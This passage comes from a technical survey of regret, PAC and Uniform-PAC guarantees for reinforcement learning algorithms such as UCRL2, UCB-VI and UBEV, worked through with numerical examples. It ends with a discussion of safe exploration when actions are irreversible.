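The ten-room example is the smallest case that these conditions allow. At 1.2 × 10¹⁰ steps, the lower bound is about 73,000, which is 160,000 times smaller than the upper bound. A factor of √(DS), about 14, comes from the size and layout of the environment, and the remaining factor of roughly 11,600 comes from the constants 34 and 0.015 and the logarithm. Most theoretical work since 2010 has tried to reduce the √(DS) factor, because it grows with the environment.

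The lower bound allows the hard environment to depend on T, but in a fixed environment the regret can grow much more slowly. If the best policy earns g more per step than the second best, Jaksch and colleagues bound the expected regret by about 34² · D²S²A · log(T)/g, plus a term that does not grow with T.

### Narrower intervals

One factor of √S in the UCRL2 bound comes from the L1 limit. Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) explain in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* that such a limit must hold for all 2^S combinations of next states, even if an action can lead to only two states. Separate intervals for each next state avoid this requirement.

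Separate intervals can also use the variance. A Hoeffding interval has the same width whatever the data look like. An empirical Bernstein interval is narrower when the outcome varies little. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2019), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, give each transition probability the half-width

2√(p̂(1 − p̂) · ln(6SAN/δ) / N) + 6 ln(6SAN/δ) / N,

where p̂ is the observed frequency. With S = A = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 trials, the half-width is 0.054 for a next state that follows half the time, 0.020 for one that follows 1% of the time and 0.011 for one that has never followed.

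With these intervals, Fruit and colleagues prove that the regret grows like √(DΓSAT), up to logarithms, where Γ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. The bound contains √D instead of D because the error in an estimated average depends on how much the next state's value varies, which is usually far less than D. After a move whose possible outcomes differ in value by about D steps of reward, the robot needs on the order of D steps on average before it can make another such move. The variances over T steps therefore add up to a multiple of D·T instead of D²·T. In the ten rooms, each move either succeeds or leaves the robot where it is, so Γ = 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the factor in front of √T is then 63, compared with 632 for UCRL2 and 45 for the lower bound.

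Bourel and colleagues also replace most of the dependence on D with a local diameter. The local diameter of a state is the longest expected journey between any two states that the learner can reach from it in one step. The robot can reach only neighbouring rooms, at most two moves apart, so its local diameter is 2/0.45 = 4.4. The bound for their algorithm, UCRL3, still has an added D term. Using the local diameter makes no real difference with ten rooms, but in a row of 100 rooms, where D = 220, the factor in front of √T is about 360 for UCRL3 and about 660 for the bound of Fruit and colleagues.

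Loose intervals also make UCRL2 learn more slowly, because it uses them to decide where to explore. Bourel and colleagues report that, in simple test environments, UCRL2 and its variants ran for a long time before showing any learning. UCRL3 shortened this initial phase by about a factor of ten compared with UCRL2. The main problem was therefore unnecessarily wide intervals rather than optimism.

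### The span in place of the diameter

The diameter D can depend on trips that the robot never needs to make. Suppose the ten rooms also have an empty cupboard that takes 1,000 attempts to enter and one step to leave. D rises from 20 to at least 1,000, and the UCRL2 bound rises at least fiftyfold, although the robot's task is no harder.

The span avoids this. It is the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states under the best policy. A robot that starts in the cupboard loses at most the reward of the steps it needs to reach the best room, so the span is at most about 21. Jaksch and colleagues noted that the span never exceeds D. The span also stays finite if the environment has states that the learner can leave but never enter again. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gives the corresponding lower bound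 as a multiple of √(span · SAT).

EBF, from *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019), was the first algorithm to match this rate. It needs to know the span in advance, and each new policy requires solving an optimisation problem for which no efficient method exists. Boone and Zhang removed both obstacles with PMEVI-DT, which estimates from the data how much the values of states differ and restricts the optimistic search to models that agree with the estimate. But its regret bound has a second term that grows like T^(9/20), only slightly slower than √T, so the second term stays larger than the first until T is extremely large.

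*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives formulas for this waiting time, or burn-in, for several algorithms. The table applies them to S = A = 10 and a span of 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Main term of the regret | Needs the span in advance? | Efficient to compute? | Steps before the optimal rate applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
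| UCRL2 (2010) | DS√(AT) | No | Yes | Never |
| EBF (2019) | √(span · SAT) | Yes | No | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| PMEVI-DT (2024) | √(span · SAT) | No | Yes | 10⁷³ |
| FOCUS (2026) | √(span · SAT) | Yes | Yes | 2 × 10⁵ |
| FOCUS (2026) | √(span · SAT) | No | Yes | 4 × 10⁶ |

FOCUS, the algorithm of Zamir and colleagues, uses bonuses, as UCB-VI does, and caps the value of every state at a fixed amount above the lowest value. That amount is twice the span if the span is known. Otherwise it is √(T/(S³A)), which grows with the planned number of steps T. With S = A = 10, the amount reaches 20 at T = 4 million, where the table's guarantee without prior knowledge begins.

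Some extra regret is unavoidable when the span is unknown. Zamir and colleagues construct pairs of environments with very different spans and prove that any algorithm that does well in both must have an extra regret term of order span² · SA. They also show that FOCUS does much better in deterministic environments. If the span is known, its regret there is of order span · SA and does not grow with T, apart from logarithms.

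### Environments that reset

Resets make the analysis easier, since a bad action can affect only the rest of the episode. H takes over the role of D. In the results below, each reward lies between 0 and 1, so an episode can yield up to H. (Foster and Rakhlin limit the total to 1.)

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) closed the gap between the upper and lower regret bounds for episodic problems. It proves that UCB-VI has regret of order √(HSAT), which equals H√(SAK), when there are enough episodes and the dynamics are the same at every step. The proof removes a factor of √S by directly bounding the error in the expected value of the next state, instead of the errors in all S transition probabilities. This works for the optimal values because they do not depend on the data. Using the learner's own values adds an error term that grows at most logarithmically with K.

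The other improvement, a factor of √H, comes from Bernstein bonuses. The variances of the next state's value, added up over an episode, equal the variance of the episode's total reward. For H = 20, that variance is at most of order H² = 400, whereas 20 worst-case variances would add up to order H³ = 8,000.

If the dynamics may differ from step to step, the learner has to estimate H separate tables, and the regret of the best possible algorithm is of order

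√(S · A · H³ · K),

up to logarithms. No algorithm can beat this rate in every environment once K is at least SAH. With fewer episodes, there are environments in which any algorithm loses a constant fraction of all the reward. With S = A = 10 and H = 20, SAH is 2,000 episodes. After a million episodes, the formula gives about 890,000, or 4.5% of the 20 million units of reward that a million episodes could yield at most.

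In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculate that UCB-VI reaches this rate only after about S³AH³ episodes, or 80 million in the example. Even the best earlier results needed 200,000. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of the right order for every K, using a modified version of an optimistic algorithm called MVP. Like UCRL2, the modified version updates its model only when a count has doubled. Earlier proofs for model-based algorithms needed far more than S² samples, because the transition table has on the order of S² entries and the estimates of transitions and values depend on the same data. The new proof separates the errors in these two estimates with far fewer samples.

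The claim that no burn-in remains applies only to the order of growth. The bound has the fifth power of log(SAHK/δ) under the square root, so in the example with δ = 0.05 it stays above the trivial limit HK for about 1.2 × 10¹¹ episodes, even if the unstated constant is only 1. The full bound for UCB-VI also has a term that does not grow with K, whose constant of 2,500 makes the bound uninformative for the first 1.7 × 10¹² steps, far longer than for UCRL2 in the ten rooms.

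*A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) tightens both the bonuses and the proof to improve the constants, and compares the result with the original UCB-VI and with MVP. In its experiments, better constants clearly improved performance. The paper concludes that UCB-VI remains a practical choice, even though MVP has the stronger guarantee for small K.

*Closing the Log Gap* (2026) studies the logarithms that separate the upper and lower bounds. Another open question is whether long episodes make learning harder when the dynamics stay the same from step to step. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) proves a rate of √(SAK), which does not contain H. A bound of this kind requires a fixed limit on the total reward of an episode. This rate is the best possible for a problem with S situations and a single choice in each episode, so planning over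 many steps adds nothing to the main term. However, the regret bound also has a second term of order S⁸A³, which grows with K only through logarithms. With ten states and ten actions, this term is 10¹¹, and √(SAK) exceeds it only after about 10²⁰ episodes. Nobody has yet shown whether the second term can be made smaller.

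## How many bad episodes does a regret bound allow?

An episode is bad if its policy falls short of the best policy by more than a chosen amount ε. A regret bound limits the number of bad episodes, but the limit is often large and grows with the total number of episodes. Some other guarantees limit the number of bad episodes over an endless run, and others limit the shortfall of every episode. Optimistic learners can limit the number of bad episodes over an endless run, but the last few may come very late.

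### Dividing the regret by ε

Let Δₖ = V⋆ − Vₖ be the shortfall of episode k, and suppose that N of the first K episodes fall short by more than ε. These episodes add more than Nε to the regret, and no episode reduces it, so

N < Regret(K) / ε.

For example, suppose S = A = H = 10 and each step yields a reward between 0 and 1, so an episode yields at most 10. The lowest regret that a learner can guarantee in every such environment is of order √(SAH³K), as explained in the previous section. For a million episodes this is about 316,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound therefore allows almost a third of the episodes to lose at least 1 each. With ε = 0.1, the limit on the number of bad episodes rises to 3.16 million, so every episode could lose that much.

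These figures leave out the logarithms from the previous section. Including them with δ = 0.05 raises the bound, in the form given by *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), to about 860 million, although a learner can lose at most 10 million in a million episodes.

The lower bound on regret also gives a minimum number of bad episodes. Each episode adds at most 10 to the regret, so a regret of 316,000 requires at least 31,600 suboptimal episodes. For any learner, some environment therefore causes an average on the order of 31,600 suboptimal episodes in the first million, unless the learner knows more about the environment in advance.

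A total regret of 316,000 can come from 31,600 episodes that each lose everything, or from a million episodes that each lose about 0.3. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object that regret does not distinguish such cases. A doctor choosing drug treatments, for instance, would want to tell rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects.

### PAC bounds

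A PAC (probably approximately correct) bound limits the number of bad episodes over an infinite run. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most F episodes fall short of optimal by more than ε, where F is a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

Some writers use the term PAC for a different guarantee. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls a learner PAC if it outputs a policy within ε of the best after a stated number of episodes. A regret bound is enough for this. If regret is √(SAH³K), the average shortfall per episode is √(SAH³/K), so a policy drawn at random from those the learner has followed is within ε of the best on average once K reaches SAH³/ε². With ε = 1, this takes 100,000 episodes in the example. But the guarantee does not limit how badly the learner does during those episodes or afterwards.

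Counting bad episodes leads to a similar number. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) studies PAC learners that follow a deterministic policy in each episode. For each of them it constructs an environment in which the number of bad episodes exceeds a multiple of

(SAH³/ε²) · log(1/δ)

with probability greater than δ. The result requires that ε is small compared with H and that episodes are long enough for the number of states.

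A PAC bound has the opposite weakness to a regret bound, since it allows any number of errors smaller than ε. With ε = 1, a learner may fall 0.5 short of the optimal return in every episode forever. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms do this, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

The conversion from a PAC bound to regret is therefore poor. Each bad episode can lose up to H and each of the others up to ε, so the regret is at most H·F + εK. With F = SAH³/ε² and a million episodes, the best choice of ε, about 1.26, gives a limit of 1.9 million, which is six times the 316,000 above. At a billion episodes the ratio is 19. The limit grows like K^(2/3) if the learner chooses ε to suit K in advance, and in proportion to K if ε is fixed. Dann and colleagues prove that no better conversion exists.

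### Why the bad episodes never stop

A regret bound does not imply any finite PAC bound. Dann and colleagues prove this with a learner that follows the best policy except when the regret bound has grown enough to allow another bad episode, so it keeps failing forever without exceeding the bound. In the example, suppose the bound is 316√K after K episodes and the bad policy earns none of the possible reward of 10. The learner then still fails completely about once in 63 episodes around the millionth episode, and about once in 633 around the hundred-millionth.

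That learner is contrived, but UCRL2 and UCB-VI also keep returning to actions they have rejected. The widths of their confidence intervals depend on the logarithm of the total time, so an action's interval widens while the learner takes other actions. Suppose a robot chooses between a corridor with a known reward of 0.5 and one with an estimated reward of 0.2. After t trips, n of them through the worse corridor, the half-width of that corridor's interval is √(ln(t/δ)/n), with δ = 0.05. The robot tries the worse corridor whenever 0.2 plus the half-width exceeds 0.5. It has done so about 110 times by trip 1,000, 187 times by trip 1,000,000, and 264 times by trip 1,000,000,000. Each thousandfold increase in trips adds about 77 more.

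Some of this is unavoidable, because Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can combine sublinear expected regret in every environment with a finite PAC bound for small ε. Suppose a robot chooses between a known corridor that is open on 55% of trips and a new one that is open on 50%, and a PAC bound guarantees with probability 95% that it tries the new one at most 50 times. If the new corridor is instead open on 60% of trips, each observation of it is at least 0.8 times as likely as before. The robot therefore still tries it at most 50 times with probability at least 0.95 × 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 74,000. In those runs it loses 0.05 on every later trip, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of trips, K.

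Expected regret grows very slowly here, by about 1 every 1.5 million trips. A finite count conflicts with low regret averaged over all runs, including the very unlucky ones. A learner can still have both a finite count and low regret with probability 1 − δ.

### Uniform-PAC and UBEV

Dann and colleagues call a learner Uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ε > 0 simultaneously, the number of episodes that fall short of optimal by more than ε is at most a polynomial in 1/ε, S, A, H and log(1/δ). When this bound holds, the shortfall tends to zero, because for any ε only finitely many episodes fall short by more than ε.

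A Uniform-PAC bound also gives a good regret bound. An episode with shortfall Δ is bad for every ε below Δ, so adding up the shortfalls is the same as adding up the number of bad episodes over all ε:

Regret(K) = ∫₀ᴴ N_ε(K) dε ≤ ∫₀ᴴ min{K, N(ε)} dε.

Here N_ε(K) is the number of bad episodes among the first K, and N(ε) is its limit as K grows. If N(ε) = C/ε², the integral is less than 2√(CK). With C = SAH³ = 100,000 and a million episodes, this gives about 620,000, twice the best possible order. A PAC bound for a single ε gave 1.9 million.

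To be Uniform-PAC, a learner needs intervals that hold forever but do not widen while it waits. The running average of a noisy quantity keeps wandering, and over an endless run it eventually leaves any interval whose width is a fixed multiple of 1/√n. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far it wanders, and the narrowest intervals that hold at all times shrink like √(log log n / n). UBEV, the optimistic algorithm of Dann and colleagues, uses the width

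√( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n ),

where n is the number of times the learner has taken the action in that state and at that step. (For n below 3, ln ln n counts as 0.) Total time does not appear. When S = A = H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the numerator rises only from 16.7 to 18.0 as n grows from a thousand to a million.

UBEV plans after every episode and uses these widths as bonuses, much as UCB-VI does. By the optimism inequality, a bad episode must take the learner through states and actions whose intervals are still wide compared with ε. Since the intervals never widen again, the pigeonhole argument limits the number of such visits. Dann and colleagues prove that, up to logarithms, the number of bad episodes for every ε is at most of order

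(SAH⁴/ε²) · min{1 + εS²A, S}.

The table compares limits on the number of episodes that lose more than 1 when S = A = H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The third column is for a hypothetical learner whose count is SAH³/ε².

| Episodes K | Regret bound divided by ε | Count of SAH³/ε² | UBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 (all) | 100,000 (all) | 100,000 (all) |
| 1,000,000 | 316,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 (all) |
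| 100,000,000 | 3.2 million | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 10,000,000,000 | 32 million | 100,000 | 10 million |

UBEV's count of bad episodes improves on the regret bound only after about a billion episodes, mostly because its dependence on S is poor unless ε is tiny. UBEV's regret bound grows like H²√(SAK), which is √H times the best possible rate. However, in randomly generated MDPs with 5, 50 and 200 states, UBEV learned faster than a version of UCB-VI that was essentially the same except for the log K in its intervals.

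These counts assume a table of states and actions. When the learner's function class cannot represent the truth exactly, a count may hold only for errors above some minimum. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) proves such a result for deterministic dynamics and linear features, with a minimum that rises with the approximation error.

### A limit on every episode

Uniform-PAC guarantees that there is a last bad episode, but not that it comes early. A learner could follow a terrible policy in episode one billion and still have few bad episodes in total. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a limit on the shortfall in each episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in every episode t must be at most F(δ, t), where F falls like a power of 1/t, up to logarithms. The best possible rate is 1/√t. If the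 shortfall is at most c/√t, no episode after c²/ε² can be bad, so the learner is also Uniform-PAC.

Learners that eliminate options can achieve this rate, but optimistic ones cannot. If the interval includes log t, an optimistic learner keeps returning to poor actions forever, as explained above. Narrower intervals do not solve the problem. Suppose one corridor always gives a reward of 0.6 and another always gives 0.5. An optimistic robot takes the corridor with the higher sum of average reward and 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has taken that corridor. It tries the worse corridor for the 90th time after about 28,000 trips and for the 100th and last time after about 3.9 million. A robot that alternates between the corridors until their intervals of ±1/√n separate permanently drops the worse one after about 400 trials of each.

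The optimistic robot loses less than the eliminating robot, 10 compared with 40, but makes its last mistake about 5,000 times later. We can check the 1/√t rate by multiplying the shortfall of 0.1 by √t at the time of the last mistake. The result is about 200 for the optimistic robot and grows without limit as the difference between the corridors shrinks. For the eliminating robot it is 2.8, however small the difference. Liu and colleagues prove that an optimistic learner with intervals of the log log type can have a shortfall of order t^(−1/4) at time t, which falls much more slowly than 1/√t. Their proof is for problems with a single choice per episode, but these are also MDPs, so optimistic learners for MDPs with similar bonuses face the same limit.

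Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for finite MDPs that achieves the 1/√t rate. In each phase it explores with a reward based on its uncertainty, as in reward-free exploration, until it can estimate the value of every remaining policy. It then discards the clearly worse policies and explores only with the rest from then on.

The shortfall is at most of order √(S³AH⁵/t), up to logarithms. With S = A = H = 10, this expression drops below 1 after a billion episodes. The algorithm also has to enumerate every deterministic policy, and there are 10¹⁰⁰ in this example. It shows that the guarantee is possible, but it is not a practical method. Liu and colleagues expect optimistic learners to have lower regret early on and to be overtaken later, but they leave the timing to future work.

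### When the best action is clearly better

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound that treats badly performing phases of UCRL2 separately from the rest. For any ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34² · D²S²A · log(T/δ)/ε + εT.

The first term covers the bad phases, which lose more than ε per step on average, and the second covers all the others. Dividing the first term by ε gives a limit on the number of steps in bad phases. For the ten rooms of the previous section, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 1.5 × 10¹² steps when T = 10¹³ and 1.8 × 10¹² when T = 10¹⁶. Dividing UCRL2's main regret bound by ε gives a limit of about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ steps when T = 10¹⁶. The limit from the first term still rises with log T, so UCRL2 has no finite PAC bound.

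If the best policy earns g more per step than the second best, a policy that loses less than g per step must be optimal. Jaksch and colleagues use this fact to obtain the logarithmic regret from the previous section. The term in that bound that does not grow with T depends on how long policies take to bring their average reward within g/2 of its long-run value.

For environments that reset, the gap is the smallest loss in value from choosing one suboptimal action in some state, at some step, and then acting optimally. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a result by Simchowitz and Jamieson from 2019, whose regret bound is of order

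H⁴SA · max(S, H) + (H³SA/gap) · log(K/δ).

With S = A = H = 10 and a gap of 0.1, this bound is about 11 million without the logarithm. It improves on 316√K only after about 1.2 billion episodes. From then on, the number of bad episodes it allows barely rises. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) proves logarithmic regret for a learner that does not know the gap and explores by random sampling instead of bonuses.

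The logarithm cannot disappear from the expected regret either. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) prove in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that in linear MDPs with d features, every learner has an expected regret of at least order dH³ log K/gap in some environment. Other work they cite has regret bounds that do not grow with K, but these hold only with high probability. The theorem on expected regret and PAC bounds separates average runs from typical runs in the same way.

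Optimism may increase regret here. Zhang, Zheng and Xue show that a broad class of optimistic learners can incur regret of at least d²H³/gap, ignoring the logarithm, which is d times the general lower bound. Nobody has yet shown whether other learners can avoid this extra factor of d. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) gives a possible cause in finite MDPs, where optimistic algorithms typically explore every action that could be optimal, even when one good action would be enough.

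### The unlucky runs

Dann and colleagues describe a learner that follows a suboptimal policy forever with probability δ and the best policy otherwise. It satisfies any regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, yet its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes K.

A small expected regret does not rule out disastrous runs either. If one run in K has a regret of order K, such runs add only a constant to the expected regret. Khodadadian and Moharrami report Fan and Glynn's finding that the regret of bandit algorithms tuned for the lowest expected regret has a very heavy tail, with the probability of a regret above x falling only about as fast as 1/x. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) gives the first upper bound on the regret tail of such algorithms that does not assume a parametric family of reward distributions.

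Khodadadian and Moharrami bound the whole tail of the regret distribution for a version of UCB-VI. They replace the logarithm in the bonus with K^α, with α between 0 and 1, so the learner explores more. The probability that the true dynamics ever leave the confidence set is then at most SAHK · exp(−2μK^α), where μ is a second parameter. With a million episodes, α = ½, μ = 1 and S = A = H = 10, this probability is below 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. Their bound on the probability of a regret above x falls like exp(−x²/(H³K)) at first and then levels off at about exp(−K^α).

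This raises the expected regret to order H³SA(S + K^α)/gap. In the example with a gap of 0.1, this bound is no better than the trivial limit until about 10¹⁰ episodes. The same paper's proof outline gives H⁶ instead of H³, so the dependence on H is uncertain. A larger α makes disastrous runs rarer but increases the regret of ordinary runs.

### When the failures come and how severe they are

A count of bad episodes doesn't distinguish a shortfall just above ε from a total loss, or show when the bad episodes occur. A policy certificate can provide more information during the run. It is an upper limit on the current policy's shortfall, which the learner computes from its data before each episode. An optimistic learner can compute one by subtracting a pessimistic estimate of what the policy will earn from its optimistic value. If the confidence set contains the true model, the optimism inequality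 implies that this difference is at least as large as the shortfall. Steier recommends deploying a policy only when the certificate is below the tolerated loss, though data must still be collected before then.

Bad episodes also don't necessarily match the failures a user would notice. With ε = 0.2, the robot from the first section has no bad episodes if it always takes the short corridor, even though it finds the door locked on about 2,500 of 10,000 trips. If it always takes the long corridor, every episode is bad, even though every parcel arrives. The size of the shortfall is an average, so a loss of 1 out of 10 may mean slightly less reward every time, or full reward nine times out of ten and none on the tenth.

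## Can a learner with these guarantees avoid serious failures?

These guarantees alone do not ensure that a learner avoids serious failures. Every bound so far assumes that the learner can recover from its mistakes, either because it can always return to earlier states or because the episode ends and a new one begins. If an action can permanently end the reward, an optimistic learner has no reason to avoid trying it. Learners that avoid such actions need extra information, such as a safe starting policy or a mentor to ask, and they fail if that information is wrong.

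### One action with no way back

Suppose a delivery robot works without resets and earns 0.5 per step in a corridor it knows. At the end of the corridor is a door it has never opened, with a staircase behind it. If the robot opens the door, it falls to the bottom, where it earns nothing and cannot climb back up.

The robot uses Hoeffding intervals with δ = 0.01, as in the earlier corridor examples. If its average reward so far is 0.5, the upper end of the corridor's interval drops below 1 after 11 steps. The door's interval still runs from 0 to 1 because the robot has no data on it, so the robot opens the door by step 12.

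The optimism inequality still holds. The robot expected a reward of 1 per step and gets 0, and its model soon becomes accurate. In the earlier examples this correction ended the loss, but here it comes too late because every action at the bottom of the stairs earns 0. The robot loses 0.5 on every later step, so its regret grows linearly, reaching about 5,000 after 10,000 steps and 500,000 after a million.

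If someone put the robot back in the corridor every 10 steps, the fall would add at most 5 to its regret. If the robot could climb out in 1,000 steps on average, the fall would add about 500. The assumptions of resets and of a finite diameter D both imply that the learner can recover from a mistake, and neither holds here.

A more cautious algorithm would not solve this problem, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Suppose that in a second building, the same door leads to a room that pays 1 per step forever. The robot observes the same things in both buildings until it opens the door, so it opens the door at the same time in both, on average. If that average is τ of T steps, its expected loss is 0.5τ in the building with the room and 0.5(T − τ) in the building with the stairs. These losses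 add up to T/2, so the expected regret is at least T/4 in at least one building. This holds for every algorithm, including one that never opens the door.

### Weaker forms of recoverability

A learner that only has to reach one goal does not need to be able to reach every state. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020) study such a learner in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. It must reach the goal at the lowest cost, and each episode ends only when it arrives. They assume that some policy reaches the goal from every state, but other policies may never reach it. A learner that kept following one of those, such as a robot circling a pillar forever, would have infinite regret in a single episode.

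The UC-SSP algorithm limits how long the learner follows its optimistic policy. In episode k, it picks an optimistic policy and calculates how many steps that policy needs in the optimistic model to reach the goal with probability at least 1 − 1/√k. If the learner has not reached the goal by then, it switches to policies that aim only to get there quickly. The regret over K episodes grows like √K.

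A dead end, a state from which no policy reaches the goal, breaks the assumption. To handle dead ends, Tarbouriech and colleagues assume that the learner can return to the start at any time for a known cost J, which must be at least the expected cost of the best policy. J then replaces D in the bound. For the robot at the bottom of the stairs, J could be the price of a technician's visit. The method works only for damage that someone can repair at a known price.

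### Destroyed or incapacitated

Another way around the problem is to judge a learner only from the situation it is in, the standard that Jaksch and colleagues objected to. By that standard, the fallen robot has no regret. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that even learners that meet only this weak standard are eventually destroyed or incapacitated in dangerous environments.

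Cohen and colleagues call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value attainable from its current situation. These include environments that change over time, never reset or have infinitely many states. Their theorem also assumes that the true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption). Under these conditions, the agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. A chess program loses nothing if it cannot destroy itself, but Cohen and colleagues argue that a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost most of its abilities.

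The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every course of action for as long as the opportunity recurs. Suppose it tried one only five times, although the opportunity kept recurring. Some computable environment matches the true one until the sixth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever, and the agent's data cannot rule it out. In that environment the agent would fall short by a fixed amount at every opportunity, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore make a sixth attempt, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving an endless run is zero.

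The theorem does not show when this happens, and the attempts may be very rare. It gives a slightly weaker result for agents whose value approaches the optimum only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues apply it to Thompson sampling, the version of posterior sampling for general environments, and note that this agent tries everything even if the No Heaven Assumption fails.

The theorem does not apply to UCRL2 and UCB-VI, because their guarantees cover only finite MDPs, but they also keep returning to actions they have rejected. The robot in the previous section tried its worse corridor 264 times in a billion trips. If each try carried a 1% risk of an irreversible fall, the robot would have a 7% chance of surviving them all. It could not detect this risk from its counts, because they would contain no falls until the first one.

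A learner can avoid such failures by giving up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that can safely get a reward of ½ per step, or test an alternative that may start to give 1 per step at some unknown time. After a failed test at step 100, the agent estimates only a 1 in 103 chance that the alternative will ever give that reward. Another test is then worth less than continuing to get ½, so the agent stops testing. It avoids further risk, but it never finds out if the alternative does start to give the higher reward.

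### Optimism about reward, pessimism about constraints

A learner can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about danger. It considers only policies that stay within a safety limit in every model in its confidence set, and picks the one with the highest value under its most favorable model in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true environment and the learner never breaks the limit. This is a much stronger guarantee than a bound on the sum of violations.

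On its own, this rule stops the robot from doing anything new. The models for an unopened door include some in which the robot falls, so it never opens the door. To explore, the robot needs a safe starting policy and a regularity assumption that connects the places it knows to the places next to them.

Suppose the robot drives along a loading dock and measures its stability, which must stay above 0. At the start it measures 0.4, with an error of at most 0.05, so the true value is at least 0.35. An engineer has told it that stability changes by at most 0.5 per metre, so every point less than 0.7 metres away is safe. The robot can drive there, take new readings and extend the safe area.

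If stability can actually change by 2 per metre, a true value of 0.4 may fall to 0 within 0.2 metres, and the robot may tip over on its first trip. The learner cannot safely test its assumption about how fast stability changes. It also has to check that it can get back, since a safe place can have no safe exit. Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow only actions likely to lead to states similar to those the learner has seen, and others that allow only actions from which it can probably return.

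A narrow strip of floor with a stability close to 0 may be safe, but the robot may never be able to prove it. If the best policy crosses that strip, the robot loses a fixed amount of reward per step forever. Its regret can be sublinear only relative to policies that it can prove safe step by step.

Plaut and colleagues point out that methods of this general kind rely on a lot of prior knowledge. Some assume that the learner knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. Others assume that it knows a fully safe policy and that the environment resets periodically, so they again assume recoverability.

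### A limited total of violations

Some algorithms allow safety violations and limit their total. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) proposes RHC-UCRL (Robust Hallucinated Constrained Upper-Confidence RL) for environments in which an adversary also influences the next state. Its example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may react by blocking it. Each episode has a reward and a separate safety score, whose expected value must be at least b whatever the adversary does.

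RHC-UCRL subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight λ times the safety score's shortfall from the threshold b. It chooses the learner's policy using optimistic estimates of both the reward and the safety score, so the learner may follow an unsafe policy if that policy would be safe under at least one model in its set. It uses pessimistic estimates only to choose the adversary's policy.

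Write Uₖ for the expected safety score in episode k against the adversary's policy in that episode. The total violation is

V(K) = Σₖ max(0, b − Uₖ).

V(K) counts safe episodes as 0, so they cannot compensate for unsafe ones. This improves on sums that allow cancellation. If a learner exceeded b by 0.1 in half of a million episodes and fell short of it by 0.1 in the other half, such a sum would be 0, but V(K) would be 50,000.

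Ganguly and colleagues prove that V(K) is sublinear under certain conditions, so the average violation per episode tends to zero. As with regret, the total can still grow without bound. If V(K) were √K, a million episodes could include 10,000 that each miss b by 0.1, and a hundred million could include 100,000 such episodes.

An episode can also end in an accident without adding to V(K), because b limits an average. Suppose the safety score is 1 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it falls, and b = 0.99. A policy with a 1% chance of a fall then satisfies the constraint. If V(K) = 1,000 after a million episodes, the expected number of falls could be as high as 11,000, and 10,000 of these would add nothing to V(K).

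The proof also links violation to regret. It allows each episode a violation of order 1/λ, where λ = K^κ and κ is between 0 and ½. Over K episodes this adds a term of order K^(1−κ), which the published bound includes in a factor written as 1 + α. Ignoring how hard the dynamics are to learn, the regret bound is proportional to λ√K, or K^(½+κ). For a million episodes, κ = ¼ makes both terms of order K^(3/4), or about 32,000. Raising κ to 0.4 reduces the violation term to about 4,000 but increases the regret term to about 250,000.

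Both bounds also contain a factor C^H, where C depends on how sharply the dynamics, the policies and the model's uncertainty can change between nearby states. If the constants that measure these changes are all 1, C is about 6.9, and C^H is about 250 million for episodes of 10 steps. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound C^H√K would exceed the trivial limit of HK until about 6 × 10¹⁴ episodes.

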